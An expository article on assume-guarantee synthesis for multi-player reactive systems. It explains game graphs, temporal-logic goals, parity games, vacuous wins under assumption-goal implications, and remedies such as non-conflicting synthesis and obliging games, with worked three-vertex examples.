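# Assume-guarantee synthesis for multi-player reactive systems: computing assumptions that each player can rely on

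## Reactive systems as games on graphs

Assume-guarantee synthesis is a method for constructing programs that run side by side, each with its own goal, when a program cannot reach its goal without some cooperation from the others. For each program, the method computes an assumption about how the others behave and a strategy that reaches the program's goal as long as the others satisfy that assumption. The method belongs to formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses mathematics to prove programs correct, and it takes its central model from game theory.

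A reactive system, such as a lift controller, never halts. At each step it reads inputs from its environment and sends outputs back. The environment is whatever supplies the inputs, which may be a user, the physical world, or another program. We can judge a compiler by its output because it reads a file, produces a result and halts, but whether a reactive system works correctly depends on the whole infinite sequence of inputs and outputs.

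There are two ways to make sure that such a system behaves as its designers want. Verification checks whether a finished system satisfies a specification, which is a formal description of the wanted behaviour. Synthesis starts from the specification and produces a system, often called a controller, that is correct by construction. Alonzo Church posed the synthesis problem in 1962, with digital circuits in mind. The problem now also arises in the design of robots, drones and other machines controlled by software, where synthesis is attractive because the resulting controller needs far less checking afterwards. *Permissive Assumptions in Logical Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Nayak, 2026) addresses synthesis for such machines.

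The controller does not choose its inputs, so it must meet its specification for every input sequence the environment might produce. Researchers therefore treat synthesis as a game between the system and its environment.

### The game graph

The system (Player 0) and the environment (Player 1) play on a game graph, a finite directed graph in which each vertex belongs to one of the players. *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023) describes the play as the movement of a token. The token starts on some vertex, and at each step the owner of its current vertex moves it along an outgoing edge. Every vertex has at least one outgoing edge, so the token never gets stuck. The game has no randomness, and both players see every move.

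The infinite path that the token traces is a play, and any finite prefix of it is a history. A player's strategy gives the edge to take after each history that ends at one of that player's vertices. It may depend on the whole history ("wait here on the first three visits, then leave") or only on the current vertex, in which case the strategy is memoryless. A starting vertex and one strategy for each player determine exactly one play.

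In an example game with three vertices, v0 belongs to Player 1, who may wait there (an edge leads from v0 back to itself) or move the token to v1. Player 0 owns v1 and may likewise wait there or move the token to v2. The only edge from v2 leads back to v0, so it makes no difference who owns v2, and we assign it to Player 0. Player 0's goal is for the token to visit v2 infinitely often.

Converting a specification about inputs and outputs into a game graph is fairly mechanical. Player 1 moves first and picks the input signals by choosing the next vertex. Player 0 then picks the output signals, and the two alternate forever, so each play produces one infinite sequence of inputs and outputs. If Player 0 has a strategy that satisfies the specification on every play, that strategy is the controller. If there is also a model of the controlled machine, such as a map of where a robot can drive, the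 designer combines it with the specification so that the graph contains only moves the machine can make.

### Goals as sets of plays

A goal, written Φ, is the set of plays that a player wants. Goals are usually written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds a few operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". Its basic statements here have the form "the token is in F", where F is a set of vertices. The formula □Φ, "always Φ", holds at a point in a play if Φ holds there and at every later point. The formula ◇Φ, "eventually Φ", holds if Φ holds there or at some later point. A standard requirement for a device that shares out a resource is □(request ⇒ ◇grant), which means that every request is eventually granted.

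Nesting the two operators gives two more. □◇F means that at every point of the play a visit to F still lies ahead, so the play visits F infinitely often. ◇□F means that from some point on the token stays in F. The order matters because a play that alternates forever between two vertices a and b satisfies □◇{a} but not ◇□{a}. Neither operator sets a deadline. Suppose that in the three-vertex game Player 1 waits one step on the first visit to v0, two on the second, three on the third, and so on, and that Player 0 always moves on. The gaps between visits to v2 grow without limit, but the play still satisfies □◇{v2}.

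Formulas may also mention edges. The statement "edge (u, v)" is shorthand for "the token is on u now and on v at the next step", so LTL can express conditions such as "Player 1 takes this edge only finitely often".

Nearly all work in this field uses four kinds of goal, including the three defined here. A safety goal, □F, requires the play to stay in the region F at all times. Any violation of a safety goal can be proved from a finite history. A Büchi goal, □◇F, named after the logician Julius Richard Büchi, requires the play to visit F infinitely often. A finite history alone cannot show whether a play meets this goal, because the next visit to F may still be to come. A co-Büchi goal, ◇□F, requires the play to eventually stay in F forever.

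The fourth kind, the parity goal, assigns to each vertex a whole number called its priority. Player 0 wins a play if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. Written as a formula, the goal has one clause for each odd priority i:

□◇(priority i) ⇒ □◇(priority j) for some even j > i.

Player 0 can therefore win a play in which an odd priority recurs forever, but only if a higher even priority also recurs forever. Büchi and co-Büchi goals are the simplest cases. For the Büchi goal □◇F, vertices in F get priority 2 and all others get priority 1. For the co-Büchi goal ◇□F, vertices in F get priority 0 and all others get priority 1. A safety goal also requires a small change to the graph. Every vertex outside F gets priority 1 and keeps only an edge to itself, so Player 0 loses any play that leaves F.

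Parity goals matter because they cover all ω-regular goals. A goal is ω-regular if a finite automaton can recognise it. Such an automaton has finitely many states, changes state as it reads the play vertex by vertex, and accepts or rejects according to the infinite sequence of states it passes through. Every LTL formula defines an ω-regular goal, but some ω-regular goals cannot be expressed in LTL. One example is "the token is in F at every even-numbered step", with the odd-numbered steps left free. An automaton can recognise this goal by tracking whether the step number is even or odd.

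Turning an ω-regular goal into a parity goal may require a larger graph. Suppose the token can stay at a forever, stay at b forever, or go back and forth, and Player 0's goal is to visit both a and b infinitely often. No assignment of priorities to the original vertices expresses this goal. A play that stays at either vertex forever must lose, so a and b both need odd priorities. But then a play that alternates between them also has an odd maximum priority, so it loses when it should win. One bit of memory solves this by recording which of the two vertices is due next. The bit flips each time the token reaches that vertex. It flips infinitely often exactly when the play visits both vertices infinitely often, so it is enough to assign priority 2 when the token reaches the vertex that is due and priority 1 otherwise. The new graph has two copies of each original vertex, one for each value of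 the bit.

The general construction does the same with a larger memory. Every ω-regular goal has an equivalent automaton with a parity acceptance condition. Running this automaton alongside the game gives a new game whose vertices are pairs (vertex, automaton state), each with the priority of its automaton state. Each play of the original game corresponds to exactly one play of the new game, and it satisfies the original goal if and only if the corresponding play satisfies the parity condition. An algorithm for parity games can therefore solve every ω-regular game, though the new graph may be much larger.

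### Two winning regions

A strategy of Player 0 wins from a vertex if every play that starts there and follows the strategy satisfies Φ. The vertices from which Player 0 has such a strategy form the adversarial winning region, written ⟨⟨0⟩⟩Φ. The cooperative winning region, ⟨⟨0,1⟩⟩Φ, contains the vertices from which some pair of strategies, one for each player, produces a play that satisfies Φ. Every path through the graph is the outcome of some pair of strategies, so a vertex belongs to the cooperative region if some path from it satisfies Φ. The adversarial region lies inside the cooperative one.

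In the three-vertex game, the adversarial region for □◇{v2} is empty, while the cooperative region is the whole graph. Suppose Player 1 uses the memoryless strategy of always waiting at v0. A token that starts at v0 never leaves, and a token that starts at v2 must move to v0 and stays there. From v1, Player 0 can either wait forever and never reach v2, or move on and visit v2 once, but the token then stays at v0. No starting vertex therefore allows more than one visit to v2. If both players always move on, the token cycles through v0, v1 and v2 forever, which satisfies the objective from any starting vertex.

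The gap depends on the goal as much as on the graph. The same three vertices give quite different answers when Player 0 has other goals:

| Goal of Player 0 | Formula | Adversarial region | Cooperative region |
|---|---|---|---|
| never visit v2 (safety) | □{v0, v1} | v0 and v1 | v0 and v1 |
| visit v2 infinitely often (Büchi) | □◇{v2} | empty | all three |
| finally stay away from v2 (co-Büchi) | ◇□{v0, v1} | all three | all three |
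| finally stay at v0 (co-Büchi) | ◇□{v0} | empty | all three |
| priorities 0, 1, 2 on v0, v1, v2 (parity) | □◇{v1} ⇒ □◇{v2} | all three | all three |

Player 0 can avoid v2 without help by waiting at v1. It cannot make the token settle at v0, because Player 1 can keep sending it to v1. The parity goal in the last row amounts to the request-and-grant demand, with v1 as the request and v2 as the grant. Player 0 meets this goal by always moving the token from v1 to v2. If Player 1 waits at v0 forever, requests stop and no further grants are needed.

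The cooperative region is faster to compute than the adversarial one because it only requires searching the graph for a suitable path. For a Büchi or co-Büchi goal on a graph with n vertices and m edges, Nayak gives a running time proportional to m + n for the cooperative region and mn for the adversarial region. For a parity goal with d priorities, computing the cooperative region takes time proportional to (m + n) log d. How quickly the adversarial region of a parity game can be computed was a famous open problem for decades. In 2017 Cristian Calude, Sanjay Jain and three colleagues found an algorithm whose running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial. *Favorite Theorems* (2024), a blog's selection of notable work in complexity theory, includes this result. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reports a polynomial-time algorithm for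 two-player zero-sum games of perfect information with chance moves. Long-known reductions turn every parity game into such a game, so the 2017 bound is no longer the best.

Faster algorithms do not help when the winning region is empty, however. In the three-vertex game, computing ⟨⟨0⟩⟩Φ only shows that no controller exists. In *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis*, Anand, Mallik and colleagues (2023) regard this as the usual problem with the worst-case view. Any design it produces is robust, but it often makes the environment too powerful for a controller to exist, and in many applications the environment is not an adversary. It may be another component that the same team is designing and can make cooperate.

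An assumption is meant to bridge the gap between the two regions. It is a set of plays Ψ that Player 1 is expected to keep to, and Player 0 has to reach its goal only if Player 1 does so. For example, the designers of an industrial robot may assume that workers stay out of its area while it is moving. In the three-vertex game, a natural candidate is that Player 1 does not wait at v0 forever. Under that assumption, Player 0 wins from every vertex by always moving on. A badly chosen assumption may let Player 0 win vacuously by breaking it on purpose, or may forbid good ways of cooperating.

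### More than two players

When a system has several components, each has its own specification and is part of the environment of the others. A k-player game graph divides its vertices among k players, numbered 0 to k − 1, and a k-player game adds one goal Φ_p for each Player p. Plays, histories and strategies are defined as before. For any one player, merging all the other players into a single opponent gives a two-player game with its two regions. The purely hostile two-player game is the special case in which Player 1's goal is for Player 0's goal to fail.

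The cooperative winning region for all players is the set of vertices from which one combination of strategies satisfies every goal. It can be much smaller than the regions for the separate goals. Suppose that in the three-vertex game Player 0 still wants to visit v2 infinitely often, while Player 1 wants the token to eventually stay at v0 forever. The cooperative region for each goal on its own is the whole graph, but no play satisfies both goals, so the joint region is empty. If Player 1 instead wants to visit v1 infinitely often, the endless round trip satisfies both goals from every vertex.

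Players may fail to reach a joint solution even when one exists. Nayak describes a robot arm and a person who take turns placing and removing blocks on a three-by-three grid. Suppose both want to form a diagonal, and either diagonal would satisfy both. If the robot persists with one diagonal and the person with the other, each keeps undoing the other's work and neither ever finishes. Each player therefore needs to know what it may expect of the others and what they expect of it, not just that some combination of strategies succeeds. Preferably, these expectations leave both diagonals open until somebody has to choose.

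Distributed synthesis is the problem of constructing a controller for each component so that together they satisfy all the specifications. The general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine, for every set of specifications and every pattern of communication, whether suitable controllers exist. This is because each component may see only some of the signals and must act on a partial record that differs from those of its partners. The common workaround is to assume that the structure of the interaction is known beforehand and to represent it as one game graph shared by all the players. Every player then sees where the token is and how it got there, and an algorithm can decide whether all the goals can hold together by analysing paths in a finite graph. This assumption suits robots that can observe one another in a single hall much better than networked programs that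 keep their data private.

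## How an implication can be satisfied by breaking its assumption

Designers usually attach an assumption to a goal by writing an implication, Ψ ⇒ Φ ("if the assumption holds, then the goal holds"). Player 0 then plays an ordinary game with this formula as its goal. Any strategy that wins the game reaches Φ against every environment that keeps to Ψ, so the formula captures what we mean by a correct controller. But it is also true of many plays in which Φ fails:

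| Assumption Ψ | Goal Φ | Implication Ψ ⇒ Φ |
|---|---|---|
| holds | holds | satisfied |
| holds | fails | violated |
| fails | holds | satisfied |
| fails | fails | satisfied |

A play violates the implication only if the assumption holds and the goal fails. Player 0 can therefore satisfy the implication by reaching the goal or by making the assumption fail. The second case is known as a vacuous win. A solver that works from the formula alone counts both as wins.

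### Three ways for an assumption to fail

An assumption may fail because nobody can satisfy it. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, give an example with two signals, "out", which the system controls, and "in", which the environment controls. The specification Φ requires "out" to stay on until "in" comes on, and "in" must come on at some point. This is unrealizable, meaning that no controller can guarantee it, because the environment may never turn "in" on. If we assume that "in" eventually comes on, the system can satisfy Φ by keeping "out" on. But the assumption "false" also makes the specification realizable. "False implies Φ" is true of every play, so a solver may return any controller. No designer would write "false" on purpose, but a specification with a long list of assumptions may have the same fault because two of them contradict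 each other.

An assumption may also fail because the system can break it. In the same example, the assumption "out eventually comes on" also makes the specification realizable, since the system can break the assumption by keeping "out" off forever.

The three-vertex game shows the same thing on a graph. Player 0 owns v1 and wants the token to visit v2 infinitely often. Suppose the assumption is that the token crosses the edge from v1 to v2 infinitely often, □◇(v1, v2). Player 0 can wait at v1 forever. Then the token never crosses the edge, whether it stays at v1 or Player 1 keeps it at v0, so the assumption fails and the implication holds. The goal fails too, even if Player 1 always moves the token on, although the two players could have met it together by keeping the token moving around the graph. Every strategy of Player 0 satisfies the implication here. The edge is the only way into v2,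 so a play crosses it infinitely often exactly when it visits v2 infinitely often, and the implication amounts to "Φ implies Φ". Anand and colleagues use a similar example, in which the assumption requires infinitely many crossings of an edge that Player 0 can decline to take.

It might seem that an assumption about Player 1's own edges would be safe, but this is not so. Suppose we assume that the token crosses the edge from v0 to v1 infinitely often. Only Player 1 can choose that edge, yet Player 0 can still break the assumption by waiting at v1, because Player 1 then never gets another turn at v0. A conditional version avoids this: if the token is at v0 infinitely often, then it crosses the edge from v0 to v1 infinitely often,

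□◇{v0} ⇒ □◇(v0, v1).

If Player 0 waits at v1 forever, the token is at v0 only finitely often, so this assumption holds but the goal fails, and Player 0 loses. To win, Player 0 must keep moving on from v1.

Finally, the environment may break the assumption by itself. Player 1 can break the conditional assumption by waiting at v0 forever. The implication then holds even though the goal fails, as in a vacuous win. But here Player 0 did not cause the failure and could not have prevented it. The designers accepted this outcome when they chose to rely on the assumption.

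*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the vacuous win with a coach who promises a team's owners that the team will win a match if no player is injured. The coach can keep the promise by working hard to win, or by injuring one of the players in the last few minutes.

### Vacuous wins from real tools

Many synthesis tools accept only a fragment of LTL called GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1. *Spectra* (2019), which presents a specification language for such tools, explains that a GR(1) specification consists of assumptions and guarantees about the initial state, every state, and what must happen infinitely often. A guarantee is part of the system's goal. GR(1) covers most of the specification patterns common in practice, and it has efficient algorithms.

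*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) runs one of these tools, slugs, on a maze with three columns and two rows. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so the only way between the rows is through the middle. A robot must visit the upper left and lower right corners infinitely often. It shares the maze with a moving obstacle, which is assumed to visit the other two corners infinitely often. The designers intended the robot to wait until the obstacle had passed through the middle and then go through itself. Slugs instead returned a strategy in which the robot waits for the obstacle to go up, then moves to the lower left corner and stays there forever, so the obstacle can never visit that corner again. If the obstacle does not set off at once, the robot blocks the middle passage. In both cases the assumption fails,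 so the robot wins without visiting its own two corners infinitely often.

GR(1) tools partly guard against this. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a system that must grant every request in the next step. It assumes that requests keep coming forever and that the environment never repeats a request before a grant. If the system never grants anything, the environment has to break one of these assumptions after its first request, either by repeating the request or by never making another. Under the plain implication, the system wins. GR(1) tools apply a stricter rule that the system must keep its safety guarantees for as long as the environment has kept its safety assumptions, so the system loses as soon as it misses the first grant. The rule doesn't help if the guarantee only says that every request is *eventually* granted. No finite history can break that guarantee, so the system can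 again win by withholding all grants. The maze strategy gets past the rule for the same reason, since the robot's task is to visit places infinitely often.

Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, call a specification non-well-separated if a controller can satisfy it by preventing the environment from satisfying the assumptions. An ordinary solver can check for this by solving a modified game that keeps the assumptions, drops all the system's other obligations, and replaces its goal with an impossible one. If the system can still win from a state that the environment can reach, it must do so by breaking the assumptions. In the modified version of the three-vertex game, Player 0 wins under the assumption □◇(v1, v2) by waiting at v1. Under the conditional assumption it loses, because Player 1 can always move on from v0.

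Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) use the well-separation check in *Realizability Is Not Enough*. They use slugs to generate supervisors, which are programs that choose a robot's next action when the last one reports success or failure. They tested several ways of writing the specifications in four domains, including flights of a real quadcopter. When the specifications relied on a fairness assumption about the outcomes of retried actions, slugs sometimes produced strategies that satisfied the specification but entered cycles from which the robot could no longer reach its goal. Conner and colleagues say this can happen when a specification permits an action to fail repeatedly, as well as when it contains assumptions that some executions violate, so the cycles need not all be vacuous wins. Their software reports the result of the well-separation check only as a diagnosis. It then searches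 each finished strategy for dead ends and does not build the controller if it finds one.

### What else we might want from a system

Bloem and colleagues make four demands of a system that works under assumptions. The first, which they call "Be Correct!", is that the system satisfies the implication.

The second is "Don't be Lazy!": the system should meet its guarantees as well as possible even after the environment has broken an assumption. Suppose a flight control system assumes that fewer than 100 planes arrive at the same time. Once too many arrive, the implication is satisfied whatever the controller does next, so it may stop serving planes. It would be better to ignore the surplus planes or respond a little more slowly.

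"Never Give Up!" applies when the system cannot force a win. Suppose the goal is that, infinitely often, the system turns on a signal and the environment answers in the next step. The system cannot make the environment answer, but turning the signal on as often as possible is more promising than never turning it on.

The last demand, "Cooperate!", is that the system should, where possible, allow or help the environment to fulfil its assumptions. Bloem and colleagues score the four rows of the implication's truth table. The plain implication scores 0 if the assumption holds and the goal fails, and 1 otherwise. For components that should cooperate, they propose 1 if both the assumption and the goal hold, 0.75 if only the goal holds, 0.25 if only the assumption holds and 0 if neither does. Only the order of these scores matters. When both fail, the implication is satisfied vacuously, but the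 score drops from 1 to 0, below even the outcome that the implication forbids. This makes sense if the environment is another component of the same system, because breaking its assumption then means making that component malfunction. If two components each work only to satisfy an implication, both may succeed while neither reaches its goal.

Bloem and colleagues compared eleven approaches and found that none meets all four demands. In their comparison, the assume-guarantee synthesis of 2007, which requires each process to work with any version of the other that meets the other's specification, meets the demands for correctness and cooperation but not the other two.

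### Remedies that change the strategy

Requiring both the assumption and the goal, Ψ ∧ Φ, instead of the implication would be the most direct remedy, but it is too strong. The system would have to guarantee that the environment satisfies the assumption, and no strategy of Player 0 can do that in the three-vertex game. Majumdar and colleagues describe earlier work that starts from this requirement and relaxes it step by step if no controller can meet it.

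Their own, weaker proposal keeps the implication and adds a requirement they call non-conflictingness. After every finite history that the system's strategy allows, the environment must still be able to meet its infinitely-often assumptions. In the three-vertex game with the assumption □◇(v1, v2), this rules out waiting at v1 forever, because once the token is there, Player 1 cannot make the assumption true. Always moving on is acceptable, because Player 1 can satisfy the assumption from any point by moving on too.

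We cannot express non-conflictingness by adding another formula to the goal. A goal is a set of plays, so if every play of a system meets the goal, removing some of those plays leaves a system that still meets it. Non-conflictingness, however, can be lost when plays are removed. In an example from Majumdar and colleagues, the assumption requires visits to a certain state. In one system that state is always reachable, although one possible play circles forever without visiting it. A second system has only this circling play. The first system is non-conflicting and the second is not, so whether the circling play is acceptable depends on which other plays the system allows.

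The requirement therefore needs its own algorithm. The standard GR(1) algorithm builds up the set of winning states step by step. It adds a state if, from there, the system can either force progress towards its goal or keep the play away from the states that the assumption requires. The algorithm does not distinguish between these two cases, so it admits vacuous wins. The new algorithm adds a state of the second type only if some edge from it also leads a step closer to the goal. This works only if every play that meets the goal also meets the assumption. Where some do not, the missing assumptions become part of the system's goal. This does not change which plays satisfy the implication, because "Ψ implies Φ" is equivalent to "Ψ implies both Φ and Ψ".

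In the worst case, the number of operations on sets of states grows with the square of the number of states for both algorithms. In practice the new one takes longer. Majumdar and colleagues ran both on mazes of different sizes, first with the original obstacle and then with one that can move two cells at a time and jump over the robot, so that the robot can no longer break the assumption. The table gives the number of states in each strategy and the time taken to compute it.

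| Columns × rows | Standard, original obstacle | Non-conflicting, original obstacle | Standard, jumping obstacle | Non-conflicting, jumping obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 (under 1 s) | 46 (under 1 s) | 35 (under 1 s) | 50 (under 1 s) |
| 3 × 10 | 34 (under 1 s) | 1,401 (8 s) | 1,119 (1 s) | 1,513 (13 s) |
| 3 × 20 | 64 (21 s) | 5,799 (201 s) | 3,926 (37 s) | 6,000 (163 s) |
| 63 × 2 | 397 (under 1 s) | 14,259 (32 s) | 4,938 (2 s) | 15,465 (54 s) |

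With the original obstacle, every strategy from the standard algorithm blocks the obstacle. These strategies are small because parking a robot takes little planning, so the first two columns of results are not a fair comparison. The jumping obstacle gives a fairer comparison, in which the non-conflicting strategies are about 1.4 to 3.1 times as large as the standard ones and still take several times longer to compute on the larger mazes.

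A non-conflicting strategy only has to leave the environment *some* way of keeping its assumption, which the real environment may not be able to use. Majumdar and colleagues point out that if the obstacle had to return to the lower left corner to recharge its battery before going on to the upper right, the robot would be in its way under their preferred strategy. Their method assumes that the environment is as flexible as the game graph allows. In *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024) similarly synthesize controllers that never prevent the environment from satisfying any of its assumptions.

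An older and more general form of the idea appears in *Obliging Games* (Chatterjee, Horn and Löding, 2010), where the system must guarantee a strong condition whatever its opponent does, and must always allow the opponent to satisfy a weak one. If the strong condition is the goal Φ itself, obliging games are harder to win than the games of Majumdar and colleagues, because the system has to reach Φ even when the environment breaks its assumption. The system could not do this in the three-vertex game. If the strong condition is instead the implication Ψ ⇒ Φ and the weak condition is Ψ, the system wins the three-vertex game by always moving on, and the requirement is essentially non-conflictingness. *Faster and Smaller Solutions of Obliging Games* (Hausmann and Piterman, 2024) therefore treats environmentally-friendly GR(1) synthesis as a special case of obliging games.

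How hard an obliging game is to solve depends on the type of condition. For Muller conditions, which depend only on the set of vertices that a play visits infinitely often, Chatterjee, Horn and Löding translate an obliging game into an ordinary one in linear time. For Streett conditions, which require every type of request made infinitely often to be granted infinitely often, they show that deciding the winner is co-NP-complete, so probably no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

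Strategies may also need a lot of memory, although Hausmann and Piterman have reduced this considerably. In their method, the system proposes a future path, made of a finite stretch followed by a loop, on which both conditions hold. The opponent may leave the path at any vertex where it has the move, and the system must then propose a new path from the token's new position. If the opponent eventually stops leaving, the play satisfies both conditions. If it keeps leaving forever, the system only has to meet the strong condition. Suppose the strong condition is a parity goal with d priorities, the weak one is a Streett condition with k pairs, and the graph has n vertices. The earlier bound on memory was 2^(k+1)·d·k, and the new one is (2d + 2k)·n. For d = 4, k = 10 and n = 100, the bound falls from 81,920 memory states to 2,800.

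### Remedies that change the assumption

We can also restrict which assumptions we allow, instead of asking more of the strategy. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann require that some implementation of the environment satisfies the assumption whatever the system does. This rules out "false". It also rules out "out eventually comes on", because the environment does not control that signal. Anand and colleagues use the same idea when they call an assumption implementable if Player 1 can enforce it from every vertex.

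We can test this by swapping the players' roles and using an ordinary solver to check whether the environment can win with the assumption as its goal. In the three-vertex game, Player 1 cannot guarantee □◇(v1, v2), but it can guarantee the conditional assumption by always moving on from v0. Bloem and colleagues note that if an assumption passes this test, no synthesized system can prevent the environment from fulfilling it. Any solver for the plain implication is then sufficient.

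The drawback of this rule is that it is strict, and Bloem and colleagues call it "rather strong". The assumption in the maze fails the test because the robot can park in one of the obstacle's corners. Yet the assumption is sensible if the obstacle is a second robot with its own tasks, and non-conflicting synthesis can use it unchanged. Under the stricter rule, the designer would have to rewrite it, for instance by requiring the obstacle to visit its corners only if the robot does not block it forever. Such rewriting is hard to do by hand in larger specifications, which is one reason to compute assumptions automatically.

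### When the plain implication is good enough

The implication is simple and works with existing tools. If Ψ and Φ are ω-regular, then Ψ ⇒ Φ is too, and any parity game solver can handle it. GR(1) tools are built for formulas of this form. By contrast, non-conflictingness and obliging games both require extra machinery.

Bloem and colleagues accept that a designer may also want the system to win vacuously, by forcing the environment to break its assumptions, if the environment really is an adversary. A system that defends itself against an attacker has no reason to help the attacker satisfy the assumptions.

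The implication does no harm if the system cannot influence whether the assumption holds. This is the case for a non-contradictory assumption that mentions only inputs, such as one about the weather, when the environment may choose any input at any step. The environment can then satisfy the assumption by sending a suitable sequence of inputs, whatever the system does. But restricting designers to assumptions about inputs would rule out useful ones, like "no repeated request before a grant", which mentions an output. The restriction would also not be enough on a game graph that limits the environment's moves. An assumption that the obstacle visits corners mentions only the obstacle's own position, but the robot can still keep it out of them.

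## Assumptions about plays and assumptions about strategies

The implication Ψ ⇒ Φ applies to each play separately, so it does not distinguish a Player 1 strategy that guarantees the assumption Ψ from one that happens to satisfy it on a particular play. The distinction matters when the environment is another component with its own controller, because its designers would normally give it a strategy that satisfies Ψ whatever Player 0 does. "Winning under an assumption" can therefore mean either that Player 0 achieves Φ on every play that satisfies Ψ, or that Player 0 achieves Φ only against Player 1 strategies that guarantee Ψ.

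Under the *play meaning*, a strategy of Player 0 wins from a vertex v under Ψ if every play that starts at v and follows the strategy either violates Ψ or satisfies Φ. Equivalently, the strategy wins from v in the ordinary game with objective Ψ → Φ.

The *strategy meaning* restricts Player 1's strategies instead. A strategy of Player 1 complies with Ψ if all its plays satisfy Ψ, from every starting vertex and against every strategy of Player 0. Player 0's strategy wins from v under Ψ if it achieves Φ from v against every compliant strategy. The region ⟨⟨0⟩⟩_Ψ Φ is the set of vertices from which Player 0 has such a strategy. Anand and colleagues chose this definition for distributed systems, where the designer of one component may not know which strategies the other components will use.

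A strategy of Player 0 that wins under the play meaning also wins under the strategy meaning. Such a strategy and any compliant strategy of Player 1 together produce one play from v. This play satisfies Ψ because Player 1's strategy is compliant. It also follows Player 0's winning strategy, so it must violate Ψ or satisfy Φ, and therefore it satisfies Φ.

### A game in which the two meanings differ

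The converse fails, as Anand and colleagues show with a small game, slightly adapted here. The graph has three vertices, a, b and c. Player 1 owns a, and may wait there or move the token to b along the edge e0. Player 0 owns b, and may move the token to c along e1 or back to a along e2. The only edge from c leads to a. Player 0 wants the token to eventually stay at a forever, ◇□{a}. The assumption Ψ1 holds if and only if the token either never crosses e0 or crosses e1 immediately after crossing e0 for the first time.

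Player 1 does not control b. If it moves the token there, Player 0 can take e2 and make Ψ1 false, so a strategy of Player 1 complies with Ψ1 only if it never takes e0. Against such a strategy, the token reaches a within two steps and stays there, whatever Player 0 does. So if Ψ1 is read as an assumption about strategies, every strategy of Player 0 wins under Ψ1.

One of these strategies is to take e1 on every visit to b. If Player 1 crosses e0 whenever it can, the play repeats a, b, c forever. The token crosses e1 right after its first crossing of e0, so the play satisfies Ψ1, but the token never settles at a. This strategy therefore loses under the play meaning, even though Player 1 did not comply with Ψ1. Player 1 risked violating Ψ1 by crossing e0, and the play satisfied it because Player 0 then took e1.

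### Stronger, joint and alternative assumptions

When an assumption is read as a restriction on Player 1's strategies, a Player 0 strategy that wins under it also wins under any stronger assumption, meaning one that allows fewer plays. Every Player 1 strategy that complies with the stronger assumption also complies with the weaker one, so Player 0 faces no new opposing strategies. The conjunction of two assumptions is at least as strong as either, so a strategy that wins under one of them also wins under the conjunction.

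Player 1 may be able to guarantee each of two assumptions separately but not both together. In the three-vertex game from the start, Player 0 wants the token to visit v2 infinitely often. Player 1 can guarantee that the token crosses the edge from v0 to v1 only finitely often, by waiting at v0. By always moving on, it can instead guarantee that the token crosses this edge infinitely often if the token is at v0 infinitely often. If Player 0 always moves on, the token is at v0 infinitely often, so Player 1 must either cross the edge infinitely often, which violates the first assumption, or eventually stop crossing it, which violates the second. No strategy of Player 1 complies with the joint assumption, so every strategy of Player 0 wins under it, even waiting at v1 forever.

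Joining assumptions by "or", by contrast, can allow opponent strategies that neither assumption allows alone. In the a-b-c game, let Ψ2 say that when the token crosses e0 for the first time, it crosses e2 next. Player 0 can make this false by answering with e1, so Player 1 complies only by never crossing e0, and every strategy of Player 0 wins under Ψ2, as under Ψ1. The only edges out of b are e1 and e2, so every play satisfies "Ψ1 or Ψ2" and every strategy of Player 1 complies with it. One of these strategies crosses e0 on every visit to a. Against it, the token leaves a infinitely often whatever Player 0 does, so no strategy of Player 0 wins under "Ψ1 or Ψ2".

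The reason is that a strategy of Player 1 may comply with "Ψ1 or Ψ2" without complying with either part. If Player 1 crosses e0, some of the resulting plays satisfy Ψ1 and the rest satisfy Ψ2, depending on Player 0's answer. Assumptions about plays avoid this problem because any single play that satisfies "Ψ1 or Ψ2" satisfies at least one of them. The table compares two strategies of Player 0 from vertex a.

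| Assumption | Meaning | Always take e1 | Always take e2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ψ1 | play | loses | wins |
| Ψ1 | strategy | wins | wins |
| Ψ2 | play | wins | loses |
| Ψ2 | strategy | wins | wins |
| Ψ1 or Ψ2 | either | loses | loses |

On the play meaning, each strategy wins only under the assumption that it makes false as soon as Player 1 crosses e0.

### Why the meanings coincide for templates

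Anand and colleagues compute assumptions from templates, which are conditions on the edges Player 1 takes. A template may forbid certain edges, allow them only finitely often, or require Player 1 to take some edge of a group infinitely often if the play infinitely often reaches a vertex where an edge of that group starts. For the assumptions their algorithm computes, a strategy of Player 0 wins when the assumption is read as a condition on strategies if and only if it wins when the assumption is read as a condition on plays.

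Only one direction still needs a proof. Suppose that Player 0's strategy wins from v under the strategy meaning, and let ρ be any play from v that follows this strategy and satisfies Ψ. To show that ρ satisfies Φ, it is enough to find a compliant strategy of Player 1 that can produce ρ, because Player 0's strategy wins against every compliant strategy.

Player 1 can guarantee Ψ from every vertex, so it has a compliant strategy, which we call the fallback. The new strategy copies Player 1's moves in ρ while the token follows ρ. If the token leaves ρ, Player 1 switches to the fallback and plays it as if the play had begun at the vertex the token has just reached. We restart the fallback because it might never have produced the earlier moves, and then we would know nothing about how it continues after them. If the play begins at some vertex other than v, Player 1 uses the fallback throughout.

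If Player 0 follows its own strategy from v, the result is ρ. We still need to check that the new strategy complies with Ψ when Player 0 does something else. Any play that leaves ρ consists of a finite stretch of ρ, one edge that leaves it, and an infinite remainder that follows the fallback. Such a play contains no forbidden edges. The stretch of ρ has none because ρ satisfies Ψ, and the remainder has none because the fallback complies with Ψ. Player 0 chose the edge that leaves ρ, since Player 1 was still copying ρ, and templates forbid only Player 1's edges.

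The other templates are liveness conditions, which concern only what happens infinitely often or finitely often, so adding finitely many moves to the front of a play cannot change whether it satisfies them. Because the fallback complies, the remainder of the play satisfies them, and so does the whole play. The new strategy is therefore compliant, and ρ satisfies Φ.

The same construction fails for Ψ1 in the a-b-c game. Suppose Player 1 follows the play a, b, c, a, b, c and so on, and Player 0 leaves it at the first visit to b by taking its edge e2. This finite prefix already makes Ψ1 false, whatever Player 1 does later.

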